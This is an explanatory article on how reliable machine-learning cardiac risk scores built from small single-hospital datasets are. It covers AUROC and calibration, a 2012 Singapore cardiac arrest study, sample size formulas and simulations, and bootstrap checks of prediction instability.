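# Machine-learning risk scores for cardiac events built on small single-hospital datasets: how reliable they are and how to validate them before clinical use

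## What a cardiac risk score is and how one was built in a single hospital

A cardiac risk score is a rule, which statisticians call a prediction model, that uses a patient's measurements to estimate the probability of a heart-related outcome or to rank patients from least to most likely to have it. The measurements may be age, blood pressure, a blood test, or features of an electrocardiogram (ECG, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity). Emergency departments particularly need these scores because few patients who arrive with worrying symptoms have a dangerous heart condition. Ashburn, O’Neill and colleagues (2021) estimate in *Scoring systems for the triage and assessment of short-term cardiovascular risk* that 8 to 10 million patients visit US emergency departments with acute chest pain each year. Fewer than one in ten of them has an acute coronary syndrome, which is a heart attack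 or the unstable angina that can come before one.

Staff can use a score for triage (deciding whom to see first) and to choose who gets one of the few beds with continuous ECG monitoring and a defibrillator nearby. A low score can also support sending a patient home early, but according to Ashburn and colleagues, most emergency physicians will accept missed cases only if they are fewer than 1% of the total.

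The simplest scores are point scores, which a doctor can add up without a computer. HEART gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each of five items: the patient's history, the ECG, age, risk factors, and troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. According to *Chest pain in the emergency department*, a total of 0 to 3 supports early discharge, and 4 to 6 supports observation or further non-invasive tests. The Dutch team that developed HEART chose the points without formal statistical derivation and first tried the score on 122 patients at one hospital. Because the points were not fitted to those patients, the small sample could not distort them, but it gave only a rough estimate of how well the score worked. In a later study of 2,388 patients at ten hospitals, which gave a better estimate, 1.7% of the low-risk patients had a major cardiac event within six weeks.

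A small sample does more damage to a learned score, because the score's numbers come from the data. The most familiar way to get them is logistic regression, which fits an equation of this form:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + βₖXₖ

Here p is the patient's probability of the outcome, the X's are the measurements, and a computer estimates α and the β's. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the outcome. Each β is a predictor parameter, and one predictor can need several. Heldeweg, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *A novel cardiovascular risk stratification model incorporating ECG and heart rate variability*, built a chest-pain score at Singapore General Hospital from ten predictors. They divided heart rate and one measure of beat-to-beat variation into three bands each. Three bands need two β's, so the ten predictors took twelve parameters. The team then turned the equation into a point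 score by dividing every β by the smallest one, 0.277, and rounding. The β of 2.382 for ST depression, an ECG sign of poor blood supply to the heart muscle, became 9 points, and the β of 0.773 for male sex became 3.

Machine-learning methods can work without the straight-line equation. *Acute coronary syndromes* describes the CoDE-ACS score, which combines many decision trees to estimate the probability of a heart attack. Its developers trained it on data from 10,038 patients.

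A cardiac risk score predicts an event, meaning one occurrence of the outcome, and studies define that outcome differently. Cardiac studies often use MACE (major adverse cardiac events), a composite of outcomes that varies from study to study, so two "MACE scores" may predict quite different things. Liu, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Prediction of adverse cardiac events in emergency department patients with chest pain*, counted deaths, cardiac arrests, sustained ventricular tachycardia (a dangerous fast rhythm) and low blood pressure that needed drugs or a balloon pump, all within 72 hours. They found 29 such patients among 702 at Singapore General Hospital, or 4.1%. Heldeweg and colleagues, in the same emergency department, counted deaths, heart attacks and procedures to open or bypass blocked arteries within 30 days, and found 254 patients out of 763, or 33%. *Elevated Major Adverse Cardiac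 Event (MACE) Risk With a HEART Score* uses a third definition, which includes strokes and hospital stays for heart failure within 90 days.

### Discrimination and calibration

Discrimination is a score's ability to put patients who have the event above patients who do not. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), also known as the c-statistic. To compute it, take every possible pair of one patient with the event and one without, and see who has the higher score:

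AUROC = (pairs where the event patient scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Heldeweg and colleagues repeat the common convention that an AUROC above 0.7 is reasonable and one above 0.8 is strong. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that no AUROC value is enough to make a model useful, because the measure does not account for the consequences of missed cases and false alarms. They seem to be right. The AUROC also depends only on the order of the predicted risks, not on their values.

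Whether the stated risks are correct is a matter of calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed event rates. The observed-to-expected ratio checks the overall level:

O:E = Σyᵢ ÷ Σpᵢ

In this formula yᵢ is 1 if patient i had the event and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ is the predicted risk. A ratio above 1 means that the score underestimated risk. The calibration slope checks the spread of the predictions. Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, give the standard method, which is to fit a new logistic regression to the patients in the test data:

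logit(πᵢ) = γ + S × LPᵢ

LPᵢ is the log-odds that the score predicted for patient i, πᵢ is the probability that fits the observed outcomes, and S is the slope, which should be 1. If S is below 1, the predictions are too extreme, with high risks overestimated and low risks underestimated.

A score can rank patients well but be poorly calibrated. In a toy example, 40 of 1,000 emergency patients go on to have a cardiac arrest, and three scores sort the patients into the same three groups but assign those groups different risks.

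| | Patients | Arrests | Observed rate | Score A | Score B | Score C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low group | 800 | 8 | 1% | 1% | 0.25% | 0.05% |
| Middle group | 150 | 12 | 8% | 8% | 2.1% | 3.6% |
| High group | 50 | 20 | 40% | 40% | 14.3% | 68.5% |
| AUROC | | | | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| O:E | | | | 1.0 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Calibration slope | | | | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

All three scores have the same AUROC because they rank the patients identically. Suppose the hospital monitors anyone with a stated risk of 5% or more. With score A, it monitors 200 patients, and 32 of the 40 arrests happen to monitored patients. With score B or C, it monitors only the 50 patients in the high group and misses the 12 arrests in the middle group. Score B misses them because it gets the overall level of risk wrong, while score C predicts the right total number of arrests but spreads the risks too widely.

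Real scores can have this problem too. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, QRISK2 and NICE Framingham, which other researchers had tested on 2 million patients. NICE Framingham ranked people very slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.776 against 0.771 for QRISK2, but it overstated risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for QRISK2.

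### The 2012 Singapore study

In *Prediction of cardiac arrest in critically ill patients*, Ong, Ng and colleagues (2012) tried to predict which emergency patients would have a cardiac arrest within 72 hours of arrival. The study is a useful example because its size is typical, the paper describes its methods, and the research later led to an approved medical device. Two of the researchers had already filed a patent and had a licensing agreement with ZOLL, a maker of defibrillators.

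The team set out to add heart rate variability to the usual vital signs. In a healthy heart, the autonomic nervous system keeps changing the time between beats. Earlier studies had linked changes in this variability to death after a heart attack, and a short ECG recording is enough to measure it. The team compared its score with the modified early warning score (MEWS), which is common in the UK and Commonwealth countries and assigns points for blood pressure, pulse, breathing rate, temperature and alertness.

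The patients came from the emergency department of Singapore General Hospital between June 2006 and June 2008. They were over 18, belonged to the two most urgent of four triage categories, and needed continuous ECG monitoring. The team recruited only during office hours, so patients who arrived at night could not enter the study. It excluded patients whose heartbeat was not in sinus rhythm (the normal rhythm set by the heart's own pacemaker), because variability measures are unreliable without it. This removed people with arrhythmias, complete heart block or an artificial pacemaker. The team also excluded patients who transferred to another hospital or discharged themselves against advice, and recordings that were more than 30% noise or abnormal beats. Of 1,025 recordings, 925 remained.

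An event was a sudden unexpected death, or a collapse that needed chest compressions or a defibrillator. Forty-three patients (4.6%) had one. Only nine of them had a cardiovascular diagnosis on admission, while ten had a respiratory diagnosis and nine had cancer, so the score was trained to identify very sick people in general as much as people with heart problems.

Software detected the heartbeats in at least five minutes of ECG, discarded the abnormal ones, and computed measures of how the intervals between the remaining beats varied. The paper lists sixteen of these measures, along with age and eight bedside measurements such as oxygen saturation, blood pressure and level of consciousness.

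The scoring itself starts from geometry. Treat each patient as a point in a space with one axis per measurement. Liu and colleagues, who used the same scoring method in their 2014 study, first rescaled every measurement to run from −1 to 1, so that a blood pressure of 140 would not swamp an interval of 0.7 seconds. The computer then finds two cluster centres, one for the patients who had an arrest and one for the patients who did not, and measures the straight-line distance from a new patient to each:

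d(x, c) = √Σ(xₖ − cₖ)²

Comparing the two distances gives a first score. This score weights every measurement equally, but two of the variability measures, normalised low-frequency and high-frequency power, add up to 100, so the same information is counted twice.

Next, a support vector machine adjusts the score. This algorithm finds the boundary that best separates two groups of points. If a patient falls on the arrest side, the score goes up.

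With 43 arrests and 882 other patients, a model that predicted no arrest for anyone would be right 95% of the time but miss every arrest. So the team divided the 882 into separate groups, added all 43 arrests to each group, and trained a model on each of these balanced subsets. If the groups were equal in size, there would be about twenty subsets. The models' outputs are then combined. This deals with the imbalance but adds no new information about arrests, since the same 43 people appear in every subset. About half the patients in each subset had an arrest, compared with one in 22 in the whole study. The final score, which runs from 0 to 100, therefore ranks patients by risk, and a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk.

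Ong and colleagues tested their model with a leave-one-out strategy. The computer sets one patient aside, builds the model on the other 924, scores the missing patient, and repeats this until every patient has a score. This is internal validation, an estimate of performance that uses only patients from the development dataset. It is much better than scoring patients with a model trained on them, though Liu and colleagues concede that with a small sample it may still overestimate performance.

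There is some reason to doubt Ong and colleagues' claim in the 2012 paper that their approach overcomes the overfitting that affects traditional statistical models. Overfitting means learning chance features of the development data that do not recur in new patients. Van Calster and colleagues list very flexible algorithms among its causes when data are few, and recommend simpler models for small datasets. Ong and colleagues used a linear support vector machine, which makes overfitting less likely but does not rule it out.

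### Results

The machine-learning score had an AUROC of 0.781 for cardiac arrest, against 0.680 for MEWS. Pairing each of the 43 patients who had an arrest with each of the 882 who did not gives 37,926 pairs, and the new score ranked the arrest patient higher in about 29,600 of them. The difference between the two AUROCs was 0.101, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.006 to 0.197, so the data are consistent with anything from almost no improvement over MEWS to a large one. For death in hospital, which happened to 86 patients, the AUROCs were 0.741 and 0.693, and the interval for the difference included zero.

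At a cut-off of 60, the score flagged 279 patients, of whom 35 had an arrest and 244 did not, or about seven false alarms for every arrest. The sensitivity, meaning the share of arrests above the cut-off, was 81.4%, and the specificity, the share of other patients below it, was 72.3%. MEWS, at its own cut-off of 3, flagged 32 of the 43 arrests, with about 400 false alarms. The new score's clear advantage was fewer false alarms, as the three extra arrests it flagged could easily be due to chance.

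These figures depend on cut-offs that the team chose after looking at the same patients. Ong and colleagues report that they set the boundaries of the low, intermediate and high risk bands at the values that gave the best discrimination. Leave-one-out testing scores each patient with a model trained on the others, but it doesn't correct for cut-offs chosen afterwards using every patient's outcome. Van Calster and colleagues object to statistical cut-offs for another reason. They think a threshold should come from medical reasoning about how many false alarms are acceptable for each true one, and the 2012 paper gives no such argument for its cut-off of 60.

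The abstract gives the sensitivity as 84.1%, but the results give 81.4%. The results figure must be the right one, because 84.1% is impossible with 43 arrests (36 would be 83.7% and 37 would be 86.0%). The paper also gives death "rates" of 2.3%, 29.1% and 68.6% in the low, intermediate and high bands. These are almost certainly shares of all deaths, because they add up to 100% and match 2, 25 and 59 of the 86 deaths. The actual death rates would then be about 2%, 4% and 23%, so reading 68.6% as a high-band patient's chance of dying would overstate the risk about threefold.

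The arrest rate was 0% in the low band, 1.6% in the intermediate band and 13.1% in the high band. The rate rises across the bands, as it should, but this is the closest the paper comes to assessing calibration. It reports no O:E ratio or calibration slope, and calculating either would have required first converting the 0-to-100 score into probabilities.

In their limitations section, Ong and colleagues say that results from one teaching hospital may not carry over to other settings, and that the score needs external validation, meaning a test of the finished model on patients from elsewhere, before routine clinical use. They note that heart rate variability may behave differently in patients whose illness is not cardiac, and want each diagnostic group analysed separately. They do not know how well the score would work in people with irregular heart rhythms. They might have missed some events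 among patients who went home, although they checked the records of Singapore's public hospitals. The score also uses a single recording, so it does not account for change over time. Elsewhere in the paper, they call for a larger sample because the outcome is so rare.

They say they are confident that the dataset accurately represents how their own hospital manages emergency patients. That is hard to reconcile with recruiting only during office hours, a restriction the limitations section does not mention.

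Later work in the same department raises some doubt about how stable the model was. In 2014, Liu and colleagues found that three variables did better than all 23, with an AUROC of 0.812 against 0.736. The three were systolic blood pressure, average heart rate and the average gap between beats, and the last two are nearly the same measurement. In 2016, the final model of Heldeweg and colleagues did not include blood pressure. The patients and outcomes differed between these studies, which may explain the changes. But the 2012 study cannot rule out chance, and it doesn't show whether another 925 patients from the same emergency department would have given the same model, or whether the model would work in a different hospital.

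## How many patients a model needs

Whether another 925 patients would give the same model depends mainly on how many of them have a cardiac arrest. To build a risk score, a computer compares patients who had the event with patients who did not, and the smaller group limits how precise the comparison can be. Take the average heart rate of the 43 Singapore patients who had an arrest and the 882 who did not. If heart rate varies by the same amount in both groups, the standard error of the difference between the averages is

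SE = σ × √(1/43 + 1/882)

where σ is the standard deviation of heart rate. Almost all of the sum comes from the 1/43. Doubling the number of patients without an arrest would reduce the standard error by about 1%, while doubling the number of arrests would reduce it by 28%.

With so few arrests, chance can easily look like a pattern. Suppose one patient in ten has some sign on the ECG that has nothing to do with cardiac arrest. About four of the 43 arrest patients should have it, but any number from one to eight would be unremarkable. The sign would seem to protect patients if only one had it, and to double their odds of an arrest if eight did.

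For a yes-or-no outcome, researchers often take the effective sample size to be the number of events or non-events, whichever is smaller (Riley, Ensor and colleagues, 2020, *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model*). By that measure, the Singapore dataset has an effective sample size of 43.

### From ten events per variable to four criteria

The best-known rule of thumb is to have at least ten events per variable. It comes from simulation studies in the 1990s. Riley and colleagues point out that these studies focused more on the bias and precision of the regression coefficients than on the accuracy of the predicted risks. Other researchers have since proposed anywhere from fewer than 10 to 50 events per variable.

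Developers should also count parameters rather than variables. They must include every parameter they tried, even the ones they dropped, because trying more parameters raises the chance of finding a false pattern.

Riley and colleagues recommend doing four calculations and using the largest answer as the minimum sample size, instead of relying on one fixed ratio. The figures below are for a logistic regression with 20 candidate parameters and the Singapore event rate of 4.6% (43 in 925).

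The sample has to be large enough to estimate the overall risk precisely. The usual target is a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 5 percentage points. If the overall risk is about 5%, 69 patients would achieve that, but the interval would run from about zero to 10%, which is too wide for a rare event. A margin of 1 point would take about 1,700 patients.

The predicted risks should also be within 5 percentage points of the true risks, on average. About 360 patients would be enough for this. Again, this target isn't demanding when the average risk is 4.6%, because a model that gave every patient the same risk could well meet it. An average error of 2 points would require about 1,900 patients by the same formula.

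Another criterion limits optimism, the gap between how much of the variation in outcomes the model explains in its own data and how much it would explain in new patients. The gap should be at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, which takes about 1,240 patients.

The remaining criterion, little shrinkage, gives by far the largest number.

### The shrinkage formula

An overfitted model gives predictions that are too extreme. Shrinkage corrects this by multiplying the β's by a factor S below 1, which pulls every prediction towards the average. Riley and colleagues suggest collecting enough data for S to be at least 0.9, so that the model needs no more than a 10% correction. Without the correction, its expected calibration slope in new patients from the same population would be about 0.9. The formula is

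n = P / [(S − 1) ln(1 − R²/S)]

Here n is the number of patients, P is the number of candidate parameters, S is the target shrinkage factor and ln is the natural logarithm. R² is the Cox-Snell R², which measures how much of the variation in outcomes the model will explain in new patients.

The reasoning behind the formula is fairly simple. Statisticians measure how much better a model fits than one with no predictors by the likelihood ratio statistic, LR. A useless parameter raises LR by about 1 on average, purely by chance, so P parameters contribute about P units of noise. The share of the apparent fit that is noise is then P/LR, and this is the share that shrinkage has to remove:

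1 − S = P / LR

In a dataset of n patients, LR equals −n ln(1 − R²apparent). Overfitting inflates the apparent R² to about R²/S. Substituting R²/S for R²apparent and solving for n gives the formula.

The difficulty is that R² has to come from somewhere before the study starts. For a yes-or-no outcome it cannot reach 1, and its maximum depends on the event rate φ:

max R² = 1 − [φ^φ × (1 − φ)^(1 − φ)]²

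At the Singapore event rate the maximum is 0.313. When developers have no better information, a common cautious choice is 15% of the maximum, which is 0.047 here. So

n = 20 / [(0.9 − 1) × ln(1 − 0.047/0.9)] ≈ 3,730 patients

About 173 of these patients would have a cardiac arrest, four times as many as in the Singapore study. This agrees with an example from Riley and colleagues, in which a model with 20 parameters needs 3,500 women and 175 events when the event rate is 5%.

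Each parameter requires about 186 patients, so 925 patients are enough for about five parameters. Ong and colleagues had 25 measurements. With one parameter for each, the minimum would be about 4,660 patients. An ordinary logistic regression on all 25 with only 925 patients would have an expected calibration slope of about 0.64. Their method was not ordinary logistic regression, so these figures are only a rough guide to their model.

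The 15% assumption is the weakest part of the calculation, but it seems reasonable in this case. If the log-odds follow a bell curve in both groups, the AUROC of 0.781 from the 2012 study corresponds to an R² of about 0.050, or 16% of the maximum. The minimum for 20 parameters is then about 3,500. Other assumptions change the answer much more:

| Assumptions, with 20 parameters | Patients | Events | Events per parameter | Parameters that 925 patients allow |
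|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event rate 4.6%, R² 15% of maximum, S = 0.9 | 3,730 | 173 | 8.7 | 5 |
| R² 30% of maximum | 1,810 | 84 | 4.2 | 10 |
| R² 10% of maximum | 5,640 | 262 | 13.1 | 3 |
| S = 0.95 | 7,880 | 366 | 18.3 | 2 |
| Event rate 10% | 2,410 | 241 | 12.0 | 8 |
| Event rate 33% | 1,570 | 517 | 25.9 | 12 |

The required number of events per parameter ranges from 4 to 26, so no single ratio is right for every study. For the Singapore data, the old rule is slightly stricter than the formula, allowing four parameters instead of five, but it is too lenient for common outcomes. Heldeweg and colleagues had 254 events for the 12 parameters of their chest-pain score, or 21 per parameter, which is twice the old rule's minimum. Under the 15% assumption, however, their 763 patients were enough for just under ten parameters.

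The formula can underestimate how many patients a model needs. Pavlou, Omar and Ambler (2025), in *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models*, warn that the underestimate is substantial for models with an AUROC of 0.8 or more. The formula also assumes that every patient has a value for every predictor, which is rarely true of hospital records. Martin, Bladon and colleagues (2026), in *Incorporating Missing Data Considerations into Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, simulated datasets of exactly the minimum size, then deleted some of the predictor values. The expected calibration slope often fell below 0.9, and in some scenarios models needed twice the minimum sample size to perform as well as they did with complete data.

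### Why meeting the minimum may not be enough

A slope of 0.9 is an average over many hypothetical datasets, but a hospital has only one. In *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a clinical prediction model*, Riley, Whittle and colleagues (2025) propose a way to estimate how much the result could vary between datasets. Developers start with a reference model, an equation they treat as true, and simulate a large population whose risks follow it. They draw a sample of the planned size, build a model from it exactly as they intend to build the real one, and test that model on the whole population. They repeat this about a thousand times. The range of results for each sample size gives the chance that a single dataset will produce an acceptable model, which the paper calls "assurance".

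Riley and colleagues' example is a model that predicts complications in women with pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy. It has nine predictors, which require ten parameters, and the reference model has an AUROC of 0.76. The formula gives a minimum of 456 women, which they compared with a sample of 75. Complications occur in 68% of these women, so those without complications are the smaller, limiting group. A sample of 75 includes about 24 of them, and a sample of 456 includes about 146.

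The table gives the average calibration slope over 1,000 simulated datasets, the range that contains 95% of the slopes, and the chance of a slope between 0.9 and 1.1.

| Method | Slope with 75 women | Chance of 0.9–1.1 | Slope with 456 women | Chance of 0.9–1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression | 0.45 (0.17 to 0.83) | 0.01 | 0.89 (0.69 to 1.14) | 0.36 |
| Logistic regression with uniform shrinkage | 1.17 (−5.06 to 7.58) | 0.11 | 0.98 (0.74 to 1.32) | 0.46 |
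| Lasso | 0.94 (−0.03 to 3.23) | 0.12 | 1.03 (0.73 to 1.45) | 0.47 |
| Random forest, shallow trees | 0.97 (0.60 to 1.42) | 0.40 | 1.63 (1.26 to 2.09) | 0 |
| Random forest, deep trees | 0.56 (0.33 to 0.75) | 0 | 0.62 (0.54 to 0.71) | 0 |

At the minimum sample size, ordinary logistic regression had an average calibration slope of 0.89, as the formula predicts, but only about a third of the 1,000 models had a slope between 0.9 and 1.1.

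Developers often use penalisation, such as uniform shrinkage or the lasso, to make up for a small dataset. Uniform shrinkage multiplies all the β's by one estimated factor. The lasso penalises large β's while it fits the model and sets some of them to exactly zero, which removes those predictors. With 75 women, the lasso's slopes ranged from about zero, where the predictions are useless, to above 3, where they are far too cautious. Only 12% fell between 0.9 and 1.1, although the average was 0.94. The lasso also ranked the women less well than ordinary regression, with an average AUROC of 0.62 against 0.68.

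Penalisation is unreliable in small samples because modellers have to estimate the strength of the penalty from the same few patients. Riley and colleagues reported in 2020 that when a model fits its own data very well by luck, the estimated penalty tends to be too weak, so the models that most need correcting are corrected too little. The estimate can be so wrong that, with 75 women, uniform shrinkage produced some models with an AUROC as low as 0.33, meaning they tended to rank lower-risk women above higher-risk ones.

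Collecting more data is the more reliable remedy. Bayesian ridge regression uses a penalty that shrinks the β's without removing any. With 456 women, it had a 0.70 chance of giving a slope between 0.85 and 1.15. Raising that chance to 0.90 took about 1,000 women, roughly twice the minimum.

Pavlou and colleagues argue for the same kind of target, and find that the chance of an acceptable slope can be particularly low when there are few predictors. This is because n in the formula is proportional to P, so fewer predictors mean a smaller sample. A five-parameter model built from the 925 Singapore patients would roughly meet the shrinkage criterion, but with only 43 arrests in the data, its actual slope could still be some way from 0.9.

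### Why flexible methods usually need more

The formula is for regression. Machine-learning methods can fit curves and interactions that nobody specified in advance, which also gives them more ways to fit noise. Van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg (2014) made an early measurement of this problem in *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry*. They copied the records of three groups of patients (with head and neck cancer, traumatic brain injury and minor head injury) to make artificial populations of 17,000 to 26,000. They then trained five methods on increasingly large samples. For each sample, they compared the AUROC in the training data with the AUROC in a separate half of the population, and treated a gap below 0.01 as small.

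Logistic regression generally needed 20 to 50 events per variable to reach a stable AUROC with a small gap. Random forests, neural networks and support vector machines often still had larger gaps with more than 200 events per variable.

This result probably exaggerates the problem for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. A forest of deep trees can predict outcomes almost perfectly for its training patients, however many there are, so the gap between its performance on those patients and on new ones may never close. Van der Ploeg and colleagues found that forests did about as well as logistic regression in patients not used for training.

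The pre-eclampsia simulation is stronger evidence because it tests every model on new patients and checks calibration. The forest with deep trees (up to 15 splits deep) was badly overconfident with 75 women and hardly better with 456. The forest with shallow trees (at most three splits deep) had the best chance of a good calibration slope with 75 women but no chance with 456, where its average slope was 1.63. Shallow trees are too simple to fully separate high-risk from low-risk women, so their predictions stay too close to the average. With 75 women, overfitting probably happened to cancel this out. The shallow forest's AUROC did rise from 0.68 to 0.72 with the larger sample, but logistic regression with uniform shrinkage reached 0.74.

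These simulations favour regression because the reference model was a logistic regression without interactions. A forest might do better where the real relationships are more complicated, though it would still need enough patients to detect those relationships.

Developers can now run this kind of check for their own method with pmsims, a free software package that Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) present in *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models*. The user specifies the event rate, the number of useful and useless predictors, the modelling method and the worst performance they would accept. The program simulates datasets of different sizes, fits a curve of performance against size, and finds the smallest size at which 80% of the models perform at least that well.

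Shamsutdinova and colleagues also compared pmsims with other published approaches in three case studies. The case most like the Singapore study had an event rate of 6.3%, ten predictors and an AUROC of 0.82. For logistic regression, the approaches gave sample sizes from 200 to 6,000 patients. Across the three cases, machine-learning methods needed about 5 to 10 times as many patients as logistic regression on average. The paper describes the results from pmsims as comparable to those from an older simulation package, but in the case most like the Singapore study the two gave 3,510 and 940 patients for the same target, which is a good reason not to rely on any single figure.

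Tabular foundation models, a newer alternative to fitting a model to the small dataset, may not reduce the number of patients needed. They are neural networks trained in advance on millions of simulated tables. The network takes a hospital's dataset as input and returns a risk for each new patient, without being fitted to that dataset. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (Ebrahim, 2026) compared three of them with a penalised logistic regression on simulated patients whose true risks were known. Their calibration slopes were about as good as the regression's in 36 or 37 of the 48 main scenarios. They were clearly better in only four, all with 200 patients and an event rate of 3%, or about six events.

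Ebrahim also found that a large sample did not guarantee good calibration. With 3,000 patients, more than the formula's minimum in every main scenario, and an event rate of 3%, the regression and the two better networks came close to the true risks in only 35% to 50% of samples. The test was strict because it required a calibration slope between 0.9 and 1.1, and the formula targets 0.9, the bottom of that range. Still, a dataset of 3,000 patients with 90 events is much larger than those in most single-hospital studies.

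### What developers do in practice

Few developers seem to do any of these calculations. *Larger sample sizes are needed when developing a clinical prediction model* (Tsegaye, Snell and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 36 studies from December 2022 that used machine learning to predict outcomes in cancer. Only one justified its sample size. The median study trained its model on 310 patients, and among the 17 that reported the number of training events, the median was 87.

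Seventeen studies gave enough information to apply the formula, and five of them met the minimum for regression. The median shortfall was 302 events, or about 1,010 patients. Tsegaye and colleagues based these figures on each study's reported AUROC, which may be too high and would then make the required sample size too low. When they instead assumed an R² of 15% of the maximum, only three of the 17 had enough patients.

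Some of the shortfall was avoidable, because most of the studies set aside part of their data at random for testing, typically a quarter, and many dropped patients with missing values. Twelve studies used SMOTE, which creates artificial patients by interpolating between real ones, to even out the numbers with and without the event. Like the balanced subsets in the 2012 Singapore study, this adds no information about real events.

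The same is true outside cancer research. *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*, a 2026 review of models for women who had diabetes during pregnancy, found only one study with an appropriate sample size calculation. The smallest study had 75 women, and the number of events ranged from 10 to 608 across the studies. Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2025) state in *Importance of sample size on the quality and utility of AI-based prediction* that most AI studies in healthcare give no reason for their sample size.

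Cardiac studies of this kind are still being published. *A 2-year prognostic assessment of patients with coronary borderline lesions* (Bai, A and colleagues, October 2026) presents a score from Ordos Central Hospital in Inner Mongolia for patients with borderline narrowing of a coronary artery. Of the 138 patients, 33 had a major cardiac event within two years: 20 unplanned procedures to restore blood flow, 9 heart attacks and 4 deaths. From 19 candidate predictors, the lasso selected age, diabetes, NT-proBNP (a blood marker of heart strain) and an estimate of blood flow in the three main coronary arteries. The AUROC was 0.869, or 0.842 after correction for overfitting.

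Bai and colleagues report 8.25 events per predictor in the final model and 1.74 per candidate predictor. The per-candidate figure is the relevant one, because the lasso used the same 33 events to choose among all 19 candidates. The 2012 Singapore study had almost the same ratio, with 43 arrests for 25 measurements, or 1.72.

With one parameter per candidate and R² at 15% of its maximum, the formula gives a minimum of about 1,610 patients and 385 events. If the corrected AUROC of 0.842 is right, R² would be about 0.26 and the minimum would fall to about 550 patients, still four times as many as the hospital had. The formula also underestimates the minimum when the AUROC is that high.

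The choice of predictors is also open to doubt. Patients with and without an event had almost the same average age (61.0 and 60.2 years) and rate of diabetes (27% and 26%). Both predictors could still matter once the model accounts for the others, but with 33 events the lasso could also have kept them by chance. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that some overfitting may remain, and they want the score tested on patients from other hospitals before anyone uses it in care.

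## Why a small dataset gives unstable risks for individual patients

A model's AUROC and calibration slope describe its performance across many patients, but a doctor acts on one patient's estimated risk. Even when these measures are good, that estimate can depend heavily on which patients happened to be in the development dataset. Statisticians use the term "instability" for this variation in a patient's estimated risk across models built the same way on different samples.

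Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, give an example from GUSTO-I, a large trial of clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks. Of its 40,830 patients, 2,851 (7%) died within 30 days. They drew 500 patients at random, 35 of whom had died, and fitted a lasso regression with eight predictors. The AUROC was 0.82, slightly higher than the 0.80 from the full dataset. They then built many more models on resampled versions of the same 500 patients. Nearly all of these had an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.82, but a patient with an estimated risk of 20% in the original model could have an estimate anywhere from about 0% to 80% in the others. With the full dataset, the range was 15% to 25%.

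The AUROC hardly moved because it averages over every pair of patients, and most pairs keep their order even when the individual risks change a lot.

One patient's risk is harder to estimate than the average risk because fewer patients provide information about it. In the 2012 Singapore study, the overall arrest risk of 4.6% had a 95% confidence interval from about 3.5% to 6.2%. Suppose 92 of the 925 patients had a certain ECG sign and four of those 92 had an arrest. Their estimated risk would be 4.3%, but the interval would run from about 2% to 11%. Each further predictor divides the patients into smaller groups. Regression partly avoids this problem by assuming that a predictor has the same effect in everyone, but a patient with an unusual combination of measurements still has few others like them in the data.

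### Four levels of stability

Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, distinguish four levels of stability, from the average risk down to each individual's risk. They simulated a population in which half the people have the event and a single predictor determines each person's risk. They drew 100 people, added ten useless predictors, fitted a lasso regression, and applied it to 100,000 other people. They repeated this process 1,000 times.

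| Level | What should stay the same across models | What happened with samples of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Mean | The average predicted risk | 95% of the averages were between 42% and 58% |
| 2. Distribution | The spread of predicted risks across the population | Its shape varied, and so did the calibration curves |
| 3. Subgroups | The average predicted risk in a group of similar people | Mostly 10% to 30% in a low-risk group |
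| 4. Individuals | The predicted risk of one person | 14% to 85% for a person whose true risk was about 50% |

Larger samples first stabilized the mean and distribution of predicted risks. With 385 people, the minimum sample size for this example, the calibration curves were fairly stable, but individual risks still varied widely. Even with 5,000 people, the prediction for a person with a true risk of 50% could be about 10 percentage points too high or too low. Riley and Collins conclude that the minimum sample size formulas are designed for the first two levels of stability, the mean and the distribution, and do not guarantee the other two. Developers who want precise individual risks can use pmstabilityss, a program described in *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*. It calculates the uncertainty interval to expect for each type of patient at a given sample size.

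### The bootstrap check

A hospital cannot draw 1,000 new samples from its population, but it can imitate this by resampling the patients it has. Riley and Collins recommend the following procedure:

1. Use the finished model to predict the risk of every patient in the development dataset.
2. Draw a new dataset of the same size at random from the old one, putting each patient back after each draw. Some patients will appear more than once, and about 37% will not appear at all.
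3. Build a new model on this dataset, repeating everything that went into the original, including the selection of predictors, the tuning and any splitting of the data.
4. Use the new model to predict the risk of every patient in the original dataset.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 200 times.
6. Plot each patient's new predictions against the original one.

The result is a prediction instability plot. The more unstable the model, the more widely the points scatter around the diagonal. The middle 95% of a patient's predictions form a stability interval. Riley and Collins avoid the term "confidence interval" because it would imply that the patient has a true risk for the interval to contain.

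They also calculate how far each patient's risk moves on average:

MAPEᵢ = Σ|p̂ᵦᵢ − p̂ᵢ| ÷ B

Here p̂ᵢ is the original model's prediction for patient i, p̂ᵦᵢ is the prediction for the same patient from bootstrap model b, and B is the number of bootstrap models. MAPE stands for mean absolute prediction error, although it measures distance from the original model's prediction, not from the patient's true risk.

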